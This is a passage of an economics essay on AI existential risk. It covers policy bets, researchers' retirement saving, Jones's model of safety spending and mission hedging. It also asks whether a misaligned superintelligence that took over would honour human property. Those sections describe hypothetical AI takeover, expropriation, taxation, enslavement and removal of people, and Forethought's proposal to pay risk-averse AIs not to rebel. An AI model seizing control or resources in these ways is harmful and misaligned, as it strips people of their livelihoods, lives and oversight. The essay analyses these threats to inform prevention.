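In 2026, people worried about AI debated getting around these problems by betting that governments will pass protective policies, such as a moratorium on new data centres, a serious agreement between the United States and China, or a federal AI safety law. If such a policy makes survival more likely, a pessimist who wins the bet is also more likely to be alive to spend the money.

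Suppose the pessimist puts the chance of a moratorium at 20%, and the chance of survival at 80% with a moratorium and 40% without one. Suppose also that *m* is 1 for all survivors. A claim that pays $1 if the moratorium passes costs 20 cents and is worth 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 cents. If the pessimist keeps the 20 cents as cash, it is worth only 9.6 cents, because the overall chance of survival is 48%. The bet is better than cash, but 20 cents spent today is worth the full 20 cents, so a self-interested pessimist with these beliefs should spend the money now.

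Such bets also pay in the better futures, so they are not hedges. Another useful difference from the Caplan loan is that anyone who thinks the law will fail can take the other side, even with no view about extinction.

One good objection raised against the idea is that if AI turns out safe and benefits everyone, money may hardly matter, so the winnings arrive when *m* is low. Another is that it is hard to tell which side of the bet altruists should take, because money for safety work may do the most good when a decent law narrowly passes or just fails, and much less when the danger is over or the cause is hopeless.

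Betting $100 on a moratorium also gives whoever takes the other side $100 to gain from blocking it, and ties up money that could have supported the campaign. If pessimists bid for claims because they value money more in safer worlds, the price reflects that preference as well as the probability of the event. In the example, a pessimist choosing between the claim and cash would pay up to 33 cents for the claim, even though the event has a 20% chance of happening.

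Other critics rejected the demand for bets altogether. They doubted that any trade would persuade people who call AI worriers insincere, and pointed out that people who feared nuclear war were not hypocrites for managing their money as usual.

### How safety researchers save

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers about their own money. Mint and the Greek site imerazante.gr reported on the interviews, and the table draws on their accounts.

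| Researcher | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Contributes the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Much as he would anyway |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Nothing new for about a decade |
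| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch | Covid-scale catastrophe quite likely within five years without precautions; extinction possible | Unchanged |

The man with the highest estimate saves as much as he can, so the estimates alone do not explain the choices. Six people are too few to represent the field.

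Gleave saves more for the same reason that he holds AI shares, and his choice is the easiest to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 15% chance of extinction, a 25% chance that he loses his livelihood, with an *m* of 2, and a 60% chance that life goes on as now. A saved dollar is then worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.60 × 1, or $1.10, before interest, because the risk to his income raises its value by more than the risk of extinction lowers it.

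Mowshowitz, an analyst who founded the policy nonprofit Balsa Research, says that planning for retirement gives him and his family security and peace of mind. In his essay *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he argues that a normal life is worth living even if doom is very likely soon. He compares people who expect doom to religious believers who expected Judgment Day on a particular date, and who often made poor decisions even by the standards of their own beliefs. In the earlier table, the suggested savings rate falls from 15% of income to 5% if a 70% risk of extinction falls entirely before retirement. But part of the risk in Mowshowitz's 70% estimate could fall after retirement, and part of it is the risk of a catastrophe that people survive. Saving is also easier to reverse than spending, because someone who has saved too much can still spend the money later, for example on a long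 holiday in 2035.

### Is a 0.1% chance worth saving for?

Yampolskiy told Business Insider that a 99.9% chance of extinction still leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that he would prefer not to be poor if he survived. He is planning for the only outcome in which his choice would matter. This is a good way to choose between investments, since extinction does not change their ranking. But it doesn't by itself justify saving, because he could instead spend the money now, while he is certainly alive.

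Suppose he retires in 20 years and his savings earn 5% a year after inflation, so that each dollar grows to $2.65. If his chance of reaching retirement is 0.1%, then, ignoring impatience, saving is worthwhile only when 0.001 × 2.65 × *m* is greater than 1. A dollar in retirement would have to be worth more than about 377 times as much to him as a dollar today.

But his estimate covers a century, and he will retire long before it ends. If the danger is the same every year, a 99.9% risk over a century is about 6.7% a year, and the chance of surviving 20 years is 25%. Then *m* needs to be only about 1.5. The table applies this to someone who spends $80,000 a year now. Saving another dollar is worthwhile only if spending in retirement would otherwise fall below the amount shown.

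| Risk aversion (γ) | If the chance of reaching retirement is 0.1% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $212 a year | $53,300 a year |
| 2 | $4,100 a year | $65,300 a year |
| 4 | $18,200 a year | $72,300 a year |

Assuming the danger is the same every year, Yampolskiy's saving makes sense if he would otherwise have to cut his spending by a third in retirement, or by less if he is more averse to risk. His 99.9% figure also applies only if humanity does not change course, so his overall estimate must be somewhat lower. Saving may also be a small sacrifice for him. According to imerazante.gr, he is comfortable enough to make the maximum contributions and avoids luxuries, so he may gain little from spending an extra dollar today. The case for saving fails if he expects nearly all the danger in the next few years, or if the AI that spares him also makes him rich.

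Soares and Krueger have cut their saving further than their estimates of the risk would justify. At a 50% chance of extinction, the household with logarithmic utility should still save about 8% of its income. But both men are trying to lower *h*, which the interest-rate formula treats as fixed, rather than to enjoy their money sooner. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares told The Atlantic's chief executive he does everything he can to stop the outcome he predicts. Krueger, who runs the safety nonprofit Evitable, says he has devoted his life to the problem and turned down enormous financial incentives to work for technology companies.

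## The case for paying to lower the risk

Investors can help lower *h*, the yearly chance of extinction, by paying for safety research or for campaigns to regulate AI. They can't judge this spending by the rule for puts or AI shares, because it changes the chance of extinction and earns no financial return.

### Alarms and safes

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, named two ways to deal with a danger besides buying insurance. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, while self-protection reduces its probability. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, give the example of a homeowner who fears burglars. A safe is self-insurance because it limits what a burglar can take, and an alarm is self-protection because it makes a burglary less likely. For misaligned superintelligence, a put works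 like an insurance policy, a store of food at home works like the safe, and prevention works like the alarm.

Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, writes out the standard model. A person with wealth *w* spends *e* on protection and faces a loss *L* with probability *p*, which falls as *e* rises. The person chooses *e* to maximize

*p* × *u*(*w* − *e* − *L*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − *e*),

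where *u* is the utility of what remains. Another dollar of protection is worthwhile when

(fall in *p* per dollar) × (utility without the loss − utility with it) > utility of a dollar today.

A hedge is valuable if an extra dollar would do a lot of good in the bad state, while the value of prevention depends on how much worse the bad state is than the good one, whether or not money would help there. Nobody can use money after extinction, so every hedge against it is worthless, but preventing it is still valuable to investors because they would otherwise lose the rest of their lives.

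Preventing a takeover is also valuable if people would survive it. Suppose a takeover would cut the spending of the household with logarithmic utility from $80,000 a year to $16,000. Each year at the lower level would be as bad for the household as losing about $129,000, valued at what a dollar is worth to it today, or twice the $64,000 drop in spending. Lowering the chance of 30 such years by one percentage point is therefore worth about $39,000, before any discount for delay. The household gets this benefit even if the AI would have honored no claims.

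### Why people don't insure what they love most

Tyler Cowen treats a refusal to buy puts as a sign that people don't really fear AI. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, give a reason to doubt this. They study things that money can't replace, such as family photographs, good health or a child's life. A household would want life insurance on each member equal to that person's net financial contribution plus funeral costs. A dependent child costs more than he or she earns, so the household's demand for insurance on the child's life would be negative, even though the parents might spend almost anything to keep the child alive.

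Insurance gives people money in the situations where it is most useful to them, but losing something precious does not always make money more useful. Demand for insurance is therefore a poor measure of how much people fear a loss. The amount they spend on lowering the risk is better evidence, although they may spend little because they doubt that the spending will work.

Having no insurance can make protection more valuable. Cook and Graham mention a town without fire insurance that pays $12,000 a year for a fire engine, even though the engine prevents only $10,000 of damage, from one fire a year. Lohse and colleagues likewise show that the best level of public protection is higher when people cannot buy insurance, provided the loss is fairly unlikely. Insurance can also make people careless. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes Ehrlich and Becker, who explain that insurance narrows the gap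 between people's incomes in good and bad states. AI shares could narrow that gap for displacement, but no hedge can narrow it for extinction, so no hedge gives a self-interested investor a reason to care less about preventing extinction.

### Jones's estimate

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to a whole country in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back on economic activity to avoid the virus, giving up nearly 4% of GDP.

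American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, a rate that applies to small risks. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time at 5% to 10% of their income a year. But they would pay that much only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which the spending removes part of the risk.

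A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of *T* years. At the end of the period, everyone either dies or survives to enjoy the rest of their lives. The chance of extinction is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × (1 − ξ)^*n*

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones's baseline is 1%.
- φ is the fraction of that risk that money can remove, which he sets at one half.
- ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate, also one half.
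- *n* is total spending, measured in years of GDP.

The baseline assumes that *T* is ten years and that people care only about themselves. Jones then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. This spending removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. He gets his other results by changing one assumption at a time.

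| Assumption changed | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also count one future generation | 29.5% |

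The best amount to spend is highest when the risk is large and money can remove much of it. But if spending is very effective, the best amount falls, because less is needed to reduce the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from between 0% and 2% and varying most of the other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly worked. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

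In a January interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that spending to lower the risk should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies action on a large economic scale.

### Do the benefits cover the cost?

These recommendations look too high for the assumptions behind them. At the baseline, spending a year's GDP would cost about $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a point, which is worth $33,000 to the same person.

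The gap seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he charges people for only one of those years. If they pay for all ten, the best amount to spend is zero at his baseline and in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 2.7% of GDP.

Counting the cost in full raises the risk needed to justify large spending, but doesn't rule it out. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. The best amount is about 6% of GDP at the running example's 4% chance of extinction, 8.3% at a 5% risk, and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates can still defend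 spending on the scale he recommends.

Jones's assumption about how much spending reduces the risk matters at least as much, and he chose it for illustration. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of extinction. He also assumes that the first billion dollars helps only slightly more than the next. If a few cheap measures would remove much of the danger, the first few billion could be well worth spending even at a 1% risk.

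### What a dollar of prevention is worth to one person

Suppose that $1 billion spent on safety lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each dollar then lowers it by one part in a trillion. To a person who values their life at $10 million, that is worth $0.00001, so someone who gives $1,000 gets back about a cent's worth of safety. But each dollar also protects everybody else. If 340 million Americans value their lives at the same rate, each dollar is worth about $3,400 to them combined.

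A self-interested investor will therefore spend on hedges first, no matter how much better prevention is for the country. In the running example, a claim on a warning crisis cost 5 cents and was worth up to 21 cents, or $4.20 for each dollar spent. Prevention creates about 800 times as much value per dollar in this example, but almost all of it goes to other people.

Being rich doesn't help much. A billionaire who valued their life at $100 billion would get $100 million worth of safety by giving $1 billion. For someone who values their life at $10 million, spending $100,000 on prevention would be worth the cost only if it removed at least one percentage point of risk.

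Lohse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Voluntary contributors stop paying for protection when the last dollar brings them one dollar of benefit, although society should keep paying until the last dollar brings everyone combined one dollar of benefit. In a large enough group, contributors therefore pay too little. The proof covers risks that strike people separately, such as burglary, whereas extinction would strike everyone at once. But Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) also find that people underinvest in self-protection when their risks depend on one another and they can't coordinate.

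The $3,400 figure depends entirely on the assumption that the spending lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. For Americans as a group, $1 billion of prevention is worth funding if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.00003 points, or one chance in 3.4 million. Under Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by only about 0.00001 points, roughly 1/9,000 of the assumed effect. A person could reasonably accept either estimate, or one far from both, so the decision to fund prevention depends mostly on judgments about particular projects.

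### Who should pay

Governments can solve underpayment by making everyone contribute. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think such analysis is a better guide for a democracy than longtermism, which stresses the welfare of future generations, because one prominent longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

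Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to pay for safety research. He describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races because it expects the others to race anyway and may believe it is the safest of them. A tax on every company would raise money without putting the most careful one at a disadvantage. Countries face a similar temptation, because each government can wait for another to pay. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so most of the people whom American spending protects live elsewhere. Jones points to the agreements and institutions that control nuclear weapons as a possible model.

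In size, a large fund falls between a person and a state. If $1 billion lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, any group of more than 100,000 people who each value their own life at $10 million would gain by paying together. For a pension fund with five million members, each dollar spent would give them safety worth $50. Under Jones's baseline, however, even the whole American population would be too small a group. Trustees would also have to explain to members why they spent the fund's money on protection that other funds' members got for free.

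Whether an individual should pay depends on how much they care about strangers. An altruist who values each other American's life at a thousandth of their own would still value the illustrative dollar of prevention at $3.40. That is a good reason to donate, unless the altruist refuses to act on chances as small as one in a trillion. In Lohse and colleagues' model, however, people give less when others give more, and the cuts can exceed the original gift. This is a problem mainly where many people already contribute, because a donor to a neglected project has few other donors to discourage.

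### Investing so that the money arrives when it is needed

Altruists must also decide when to give, and some want to invest the money first. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed that a foundation could buy shares in the industry it opposes, a strategy she calls mission hedging. The foundation then has more money to fight the industry when it grows and does more harm, and less money when the industry shrinks and there is less work to do.

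Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, extended the idea to other causes, including AI. He illustrated it with a climate charity that has a $1 million endowment and faces two equally likely futures.

| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Yearly return from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
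| Healthy years of life gained per $1,000 | 10 | 100 | |
| Years gained with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| Years gained with a diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The charity earns 30% less from oil shares but does 11% more good. The same buying rule applies, with *m* now measuring how much good a dollar does for others. An AI safety donor would hold shares that rise when AI advances quickly and give the proceeds to safety work.

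Hillebrandt sets several conditions for the strategy. The shares should rise because of the harmful activity itself. The market must be efficient enough that buying them doesn't help the industry, and the objection that AI shares fund the danger concerns this condition. There must also be time to use the money, so the strategy suits a gradual advance in AI better than a sudden one. Past some point, money may become less useful as the problem gets worse, because it is too late to act.

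Critics of the idea add that a donation doesn't necessarily do more good when the problem is bigger. Alarming progress in AI might lead governments to spend so much that a private donor's contribution would matter less. The donor also loses some flexibility, because a portfolio built around AI will suit them poorly if they later decide that another cause is more important.

### Dickens's comparison with borrowing

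In 2022 Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, tested whether the idea works for AI. He asked where a donor should put the next dollar. The main alternative to a hedge is a widely diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. Borrowing to invest, called leverage, magnifies both gains and losses.

The hedge's value depends partly on its correlation with AI progress. A correlation of 1 means that two things always move together, and 0 means that they have no consistent relationship. Dickens could find few listed companies that did only AI work, so he looked at comparable cases. Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21. After he removed market-wide movements, it was 0.04. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with improvement on AI tests, barely above the S&P 500's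 0.15. He concluded that a simple portfolio of AI-related shares would reach 0.3 at best, and estimated that a more carefully built one would probably not exceed 0.5.

Dickens also estimated how unpredictable AI progress is, using industry revenues, test scores and forecasts. His estimates of its volatility range from about 4% to 20% a year. If progress rarely departs from its expected path, a hedge against surprises is of little use. The table shows the correlation the hedge needs to beat a leveraged portfolio of global shares and bonds.

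| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

The hedge usually loses because the leveraged portfolio earns more on average. Dickens expects the global portfolio to return about 12% a year with enough borrowing to raise its volatility to 30%, compared with 7% for the AI shares. Even if AI advances unusually fast, the hedge must make up those 5 percentage points before it comes out ahead. It loses even on optimistic assumptions to a portfolio that favors cheap shares and shares with rising prices, which he expects to return still more. He is 70% confident that AI safety donors should not put their next dollar into mission hedging.

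Few donors would be comfortable with the alternative, a diversified portfolio with that much leverage. Dickens estimates that it would have lost about 70% of its value in the 2008 recession and 85% in the Great Depression. He says that investors who can't borrow should probably choose the hedge, because the conventional portfolio loses most of its advantage without leverage. Many ordinary donors can't borrow, so his result applies mainly to wealthy ones.

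A better hedge would also change the answer, and Dickens's correlations are the most dated part of his work. In 2022 the companies doing the most AI research were giants such as Google, and he judged that AI was too small a part of Google's business to drive its share price. Anthropic's listing gives donors a more direct way to invest in AI. Borri and colleagues also found that exposed shares do better around major AI releases, which suggests a closer link between AI and share prices than Dickens could measure, although they didn't estimate the correlation he needs.

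Higher returns on AI shares would help too. In one of his less favorable cases, they need to beat the stock market by only 1 percentage point a year to overtake the leveraged global portfolio. But a donor who buys them for that reason is betting that the market has underestimated AI.

The result depends most on when safety money does the most good. Dickens mainly assumes that an extra dollar becomes more useful in proportion to AI progress, though he admits he has no strong justification for this. If its usefulness rose much more steeply, the hedge could be the better choice. He also tried a version in which donors' wealth grows until transformative AI arrives and then stops mattering. In that version, faster progress leaves less time for investments to grow, and he found no reasonable assumptions that favored the hedge. A donor who expects AI to advance suddenly has little reason to wait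 for either portfolio to grow, because researchers need time to turn money into safety work.

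## Would human wealth survive under an AI with other goals?

Gold, land and AI shares can help after a takeover only if the AI lets their owners use them. People who advise hedging and people who advise against it disagree about whether it would. James Miller sets *k*, the collection probability, to zero once an AI takes control, so an investor who agrees with him should buy no claims that pay out in a takeover. An investor who sees a 50% chance that the AI would respect property should buy some, because *k* would then be well above the 25% threshold in the running example.

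Whether people live, can collect what they own and can buy anything with it depends on the AI's goals. The AI might want resources and either be indifferent to people or gain from what they produce. It might value keeping rules or promises, or be hostile to particular people. The probability of each goal is a separate question.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a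 stranger $77, but he doesn't because he has no wish to.

Keeping people alive could require even fewer resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people even slightly could support them all, but one that didn't care would have no reason to give up even that much energy. The size of the solar system is therefore no reason to raise *k*.

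If there are several superintelligences, one whose goals call for ever more energy is enough to use up the sunlight, even if the others would stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building AIs that pursue goals hard, because a company whose AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel would consider it a failed product and build another.

People would not survive an AI like this for long, and *k* would be zero. But the economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing everything, even if it didn't care about people, because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs that it couldn't control. An AI strong enough to control them would not have this reason to hold back.

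### How much an acquisitive AI would take

Tyler Cowen has complained that people who fear AI don't produce serious models of the danger. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) shares such a model by Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, whose conclusions are fairly hopeful. The June 2026 version of his paper, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026), describes an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it.

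If people would lose less by punishing theft than from the theft, their threat to punish is believable, and the AI buys the zinc instead of stealing it. A superintelligence could evade any punishment, so Thompson does not rely on this protection and looks for others.

Competition could be one. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move between them. If the local AI takes everything, some people leave for good and take their productive capacity with them. The AI may do better by "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay. It skims if

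δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) ÷ (*S* − *s*)

- *S* is what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything.
- *T* is what it gets every year by taking only part.
- *s* is what it can still get each year after taking everything once.
- δ is the value it puts on next year's goods relative to this year's, between 0 and 1.

The same condition applies when people can't leave because the AIs collude or one dominates the rest. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce. People who lose everything have little reason to make more zinc, so a patient AI taxes them instead of taking everything.

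Thompson says the tax would leave people enough to keep producing, but doesn't calculate it. Suppose people produce 100 a year without a tax, and each percentage point of tax lowers output by 1. The AI collects the most at a tax of 50%, when people produce 50, hand over 25 and keep 25. A household that lived on $80,000 would then have $20,000, and *m* would be 4 under logarithmic utility. If competition from other AIs held the tax to 30%, people would produce 70 and keep 49.

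Suppose also that seizing everything would bring the monopolist 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year. The threshold for δ is then 75 ÷ 90, or about 0.83. Thompson expects a superintelligence to exceed such thresholds easily, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

A long life doesn't guarantee patience, though, because the AI could reinvest what it takes. At a δ of 0.83, it would need 20% more goods next year to make up for forgoing goods today. An AI whose own projects grew faster than that would rather seize everything now and invest it, unless taxable human output grew quickly too. The condition could therefore fail at the growth rates above 30% a year that Chow and colleagues associate with transformative AI.

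A tax on payouts would affect the investor much like a lower *k*. A claim that loses half of its $1 to tax is worth about as much as one with a 50% chance of paying in full, and both pass the 25% threshold. But the AI's reason for restraint is to keep people producing, and savings come from work they have already done. It would lose little output by seizing existing shares and gold once, if it could convince people that it would leave their future earnings alone. Thompson's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that workers would keep their future earnings than that investors would keep their savings.

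### Trade with an AI that could simply steal

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same zinc. People who expect to lose any surplus produce just enough for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, so it has to pay in advance if it wants any. It pays if

β ≥ *I* ÷ *E*

where *E* is what the AI gains from the trade, *I* is what it gains from ignoring people, and β is the value it puts on goods delivered later relative to goods today. If the zinc is worth 10 and ignoring people is worth 7, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.7. People then deliver, since it would otherwise seize what little they have. A less patient AI ignores them, and they live at subsistence.

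This kind of safety suits investors poorly because it protects people who have nothing worth stealing. Someone with a warehouse full of useful metal has already produced the surplus, so the AI has no need to pay for the metal. People could live by trading under such an AI even if *k* for their stored wealth were close to zero.

Thompson concludes that people avoid the worst outcome if they can credibly threaten punishment, if they can leave, or if the AI is far-sighted. All three protections depend on the AI gaining more from having people around than from using their land and energy itself, an assumption Yudkowsky challenges.

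### When people cost more than they produce

Thompson argues that a superintelligence might trade with people for zinc even if it could mine zinc better than they can. The argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might gain more by using its computing power on interstellar engineering and leaving the mining to people.

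Yudkowsky accepts the principle of comparative advantage and illustrates it with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them to Freedonia for 30 buns, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

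The comparative advantage calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories after cars arrived because a horse's work is not always worth the hay it eats. Likewise, European settlers could have traded with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth at least as much to them as its inhabitants' labour. A superintelligence could probably use the sunlight that reaches Earth to produce more of what it values than people could produce with it.

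*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that comparative advantage applies only to parties who can refuse to trade and live on their own, which horses could not do. A conqueror who can command labour may take both the land and the labour. This weakens trade on credit, because people can't hold back their output if the AI can force them to work. Thompson expects that a patient AI that enslaved people would feed, treat and educate them when that raised their output. People would then live, but they would own nothing and *k* would be zero.

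Even people who are free to work may not earn enough to eat. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains this with a standard formula for an economy's output:

output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*L* is labour, *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. If AI can do every human job, building more AI is the same as adding workers. Investment can multiply *L* and *K*, but land is fixed. Suppose *c*, the exponent on land, is 0.1. If technology doesn't improve, multiplying labour and capital by 1,000 cuts wages in half, and multiplying them by a million cuts wages by three quarters.

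Better technology could make up for this for years, and Epoch AI thinks wages might even rise at first. But technology has physical limits. Wages used to have a floor, since workers who couldn't afford food died and labour became scarce. With AI workers, the floor depends on the energy AI needs, which could be much less than a person needs. The article puts the chance that wages fall below human subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within a century.

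Other papers reach similar results using different methods. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines eventually do all of them, but may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialize, trade and become more productive as AI multiplies. That may well be true for a long time, but the argument also relies on people controlling the wealth that AI creates, which they would not do after a takeover. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who defends comparative advantage, conceding that AI could drive up energy prices until people couldn't afford food.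 He expects governments to prevent this, but a takeover would remove that safeguard too.

Thompson's model fails once an AI could earn more from people's land and energy than from the people themselves. If the AI that collects 25 a year in tax could instead clear the land of people, fill it with its own machines and earn 30 a year, *s* rises from 10 to 30 and the threshold for δ becomes 75 ÷ 70, or about 1.07. Since δ is always below 1, no AI is patient enough to keep the people. A more patient AI has even more reason to remove them, because it gives more weight to the extra 5 it would earn every year.

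If people produced less than it cost to keep them, there would be no surplus to tax, and the AI would have to support them at a loss. Moving wouldn't help, because rival AIs would have no reason to accept people who cost more than they produced. Subsistence farming wouldn't help either, because subsistence farmers still occupy land and use sunlight.

Both arguments could be right at different times. Soon after a takeover, an AI might depend on people to run mines and power stations, and Thompson's reasons for restraint would apply. Those reasons would weaken as the AI built robots to replace the workers. An investor who expects this should count on ownership claims mainly in the early years and give little value to income that land or shares might pay decades later.

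### Paying an AI not to rebel

People have more to bargain with before a takeover, when an AI that rebelled might still lose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, as it does for most people, and then paying them to cooperate. Such an AI would take $40 for sure over a coin toss for $100 or nothing, even though the toss is worth $50 on average.

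Forethought's main example gives an AI with wealth *w* dollars a utility of

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

A sure $40 has a utility of about 0.33. A prize of $100 has a utility of 0.63, so a 50% chance of winning it has an expected utility of 0.32, slightly less than the sure payment. This AI would take any sure sum above about $38 over that gamble.

Utility under this formula can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns, so a 50% chance of controlling the universe is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI expects nothing if its rebellion fails, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, because 0.51 × *u*(394) is slightly above 0.5. At a 10% discount rate, this is equivalent to paying about 10 cents a day over time.

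A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average outcome, would want far more. With the same chance of success, it would want more than half the universe even if it were certain of being paid, and about 98% if it saw a 51% chance of payment. An AI with a ten-thousandth of the risk aversion in the main example would want $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day. Forethought considers even that affordable, because a day of a superintelligence's work would be worth much more.

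The offer works only if the AI believes it. Forethought's basic advice is to actually pay the AI, during training and after release, and to let it spend the money on its own goals after some vetting. Small payments are easier to believe than a promise of half the universe, and people can build a long record of making them. Companies could also appoint teams to make deals with AIs and keep one channel free of fake offers. A charitable trust could take on a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, or the law could let AIs sign contracts and own property.

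The AI's trust would still be hard to win, because companies control nearly everything it sees, and users and developers will probably make many fake offers. The AI might also doubt that anyone would honor a deferred payment after society had changed completely.

Such a deal won't work on an AI that is almost sure of winning. If it puts its chances at 99%, people must convince it that they are more than 99% likely to pay. Forethought accepts this and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their true goals or help make later systems safe. The training might also fail when it mattered. Developers could train an AI on gambles of up to $1,000 and test it on gambles of up to $100,000, but trying to take over the world would be a much bigger gamble.

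For the investor, these payments are a way to prevent a takeover, but they don't raise *k* if one happens anyway. After a successful rebellion, an AI with this utility function would gain almost nothing by taking people's savings. But it would also dislike any threat to its position, and it might see people who could build a rival AI as a threat.

### Rules and grudges

An acquisitive AI might adopt rules to increase how much it can collect. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers to encourage investment, and suggests that an AI could do the same with a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair procedure before it takes anything. People would then produce more because they could count on keeping some of it. Such rules would make *k* fairly high while human output was valuable, but the AI would lose its reason to keep them once that output stopped being valuable.

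An AI that valued rules or promises for their own sake might control what people can do and still leave every title deed and share register intact, even if people produced nothing it wanted. People would live unless the rules allowed their deaths, and *k* could be close to 1.

Even if an AI respected contracts, it could outbid wage earners for land and energy, so their money might buy little. People who own assets would do much better. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that most people could prosper after wages collapse because they would also have income from investments. Their argument is about automation, not a takeover, but it would carry over if the AI honored ownership. Shares and land would then be good hedges for anyone who now lives mainly on a salary. The exact rules would matter, though, because an AI that kept its promises only to the letter could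 let shareholders keep their shares but stop the company from paying dividends.

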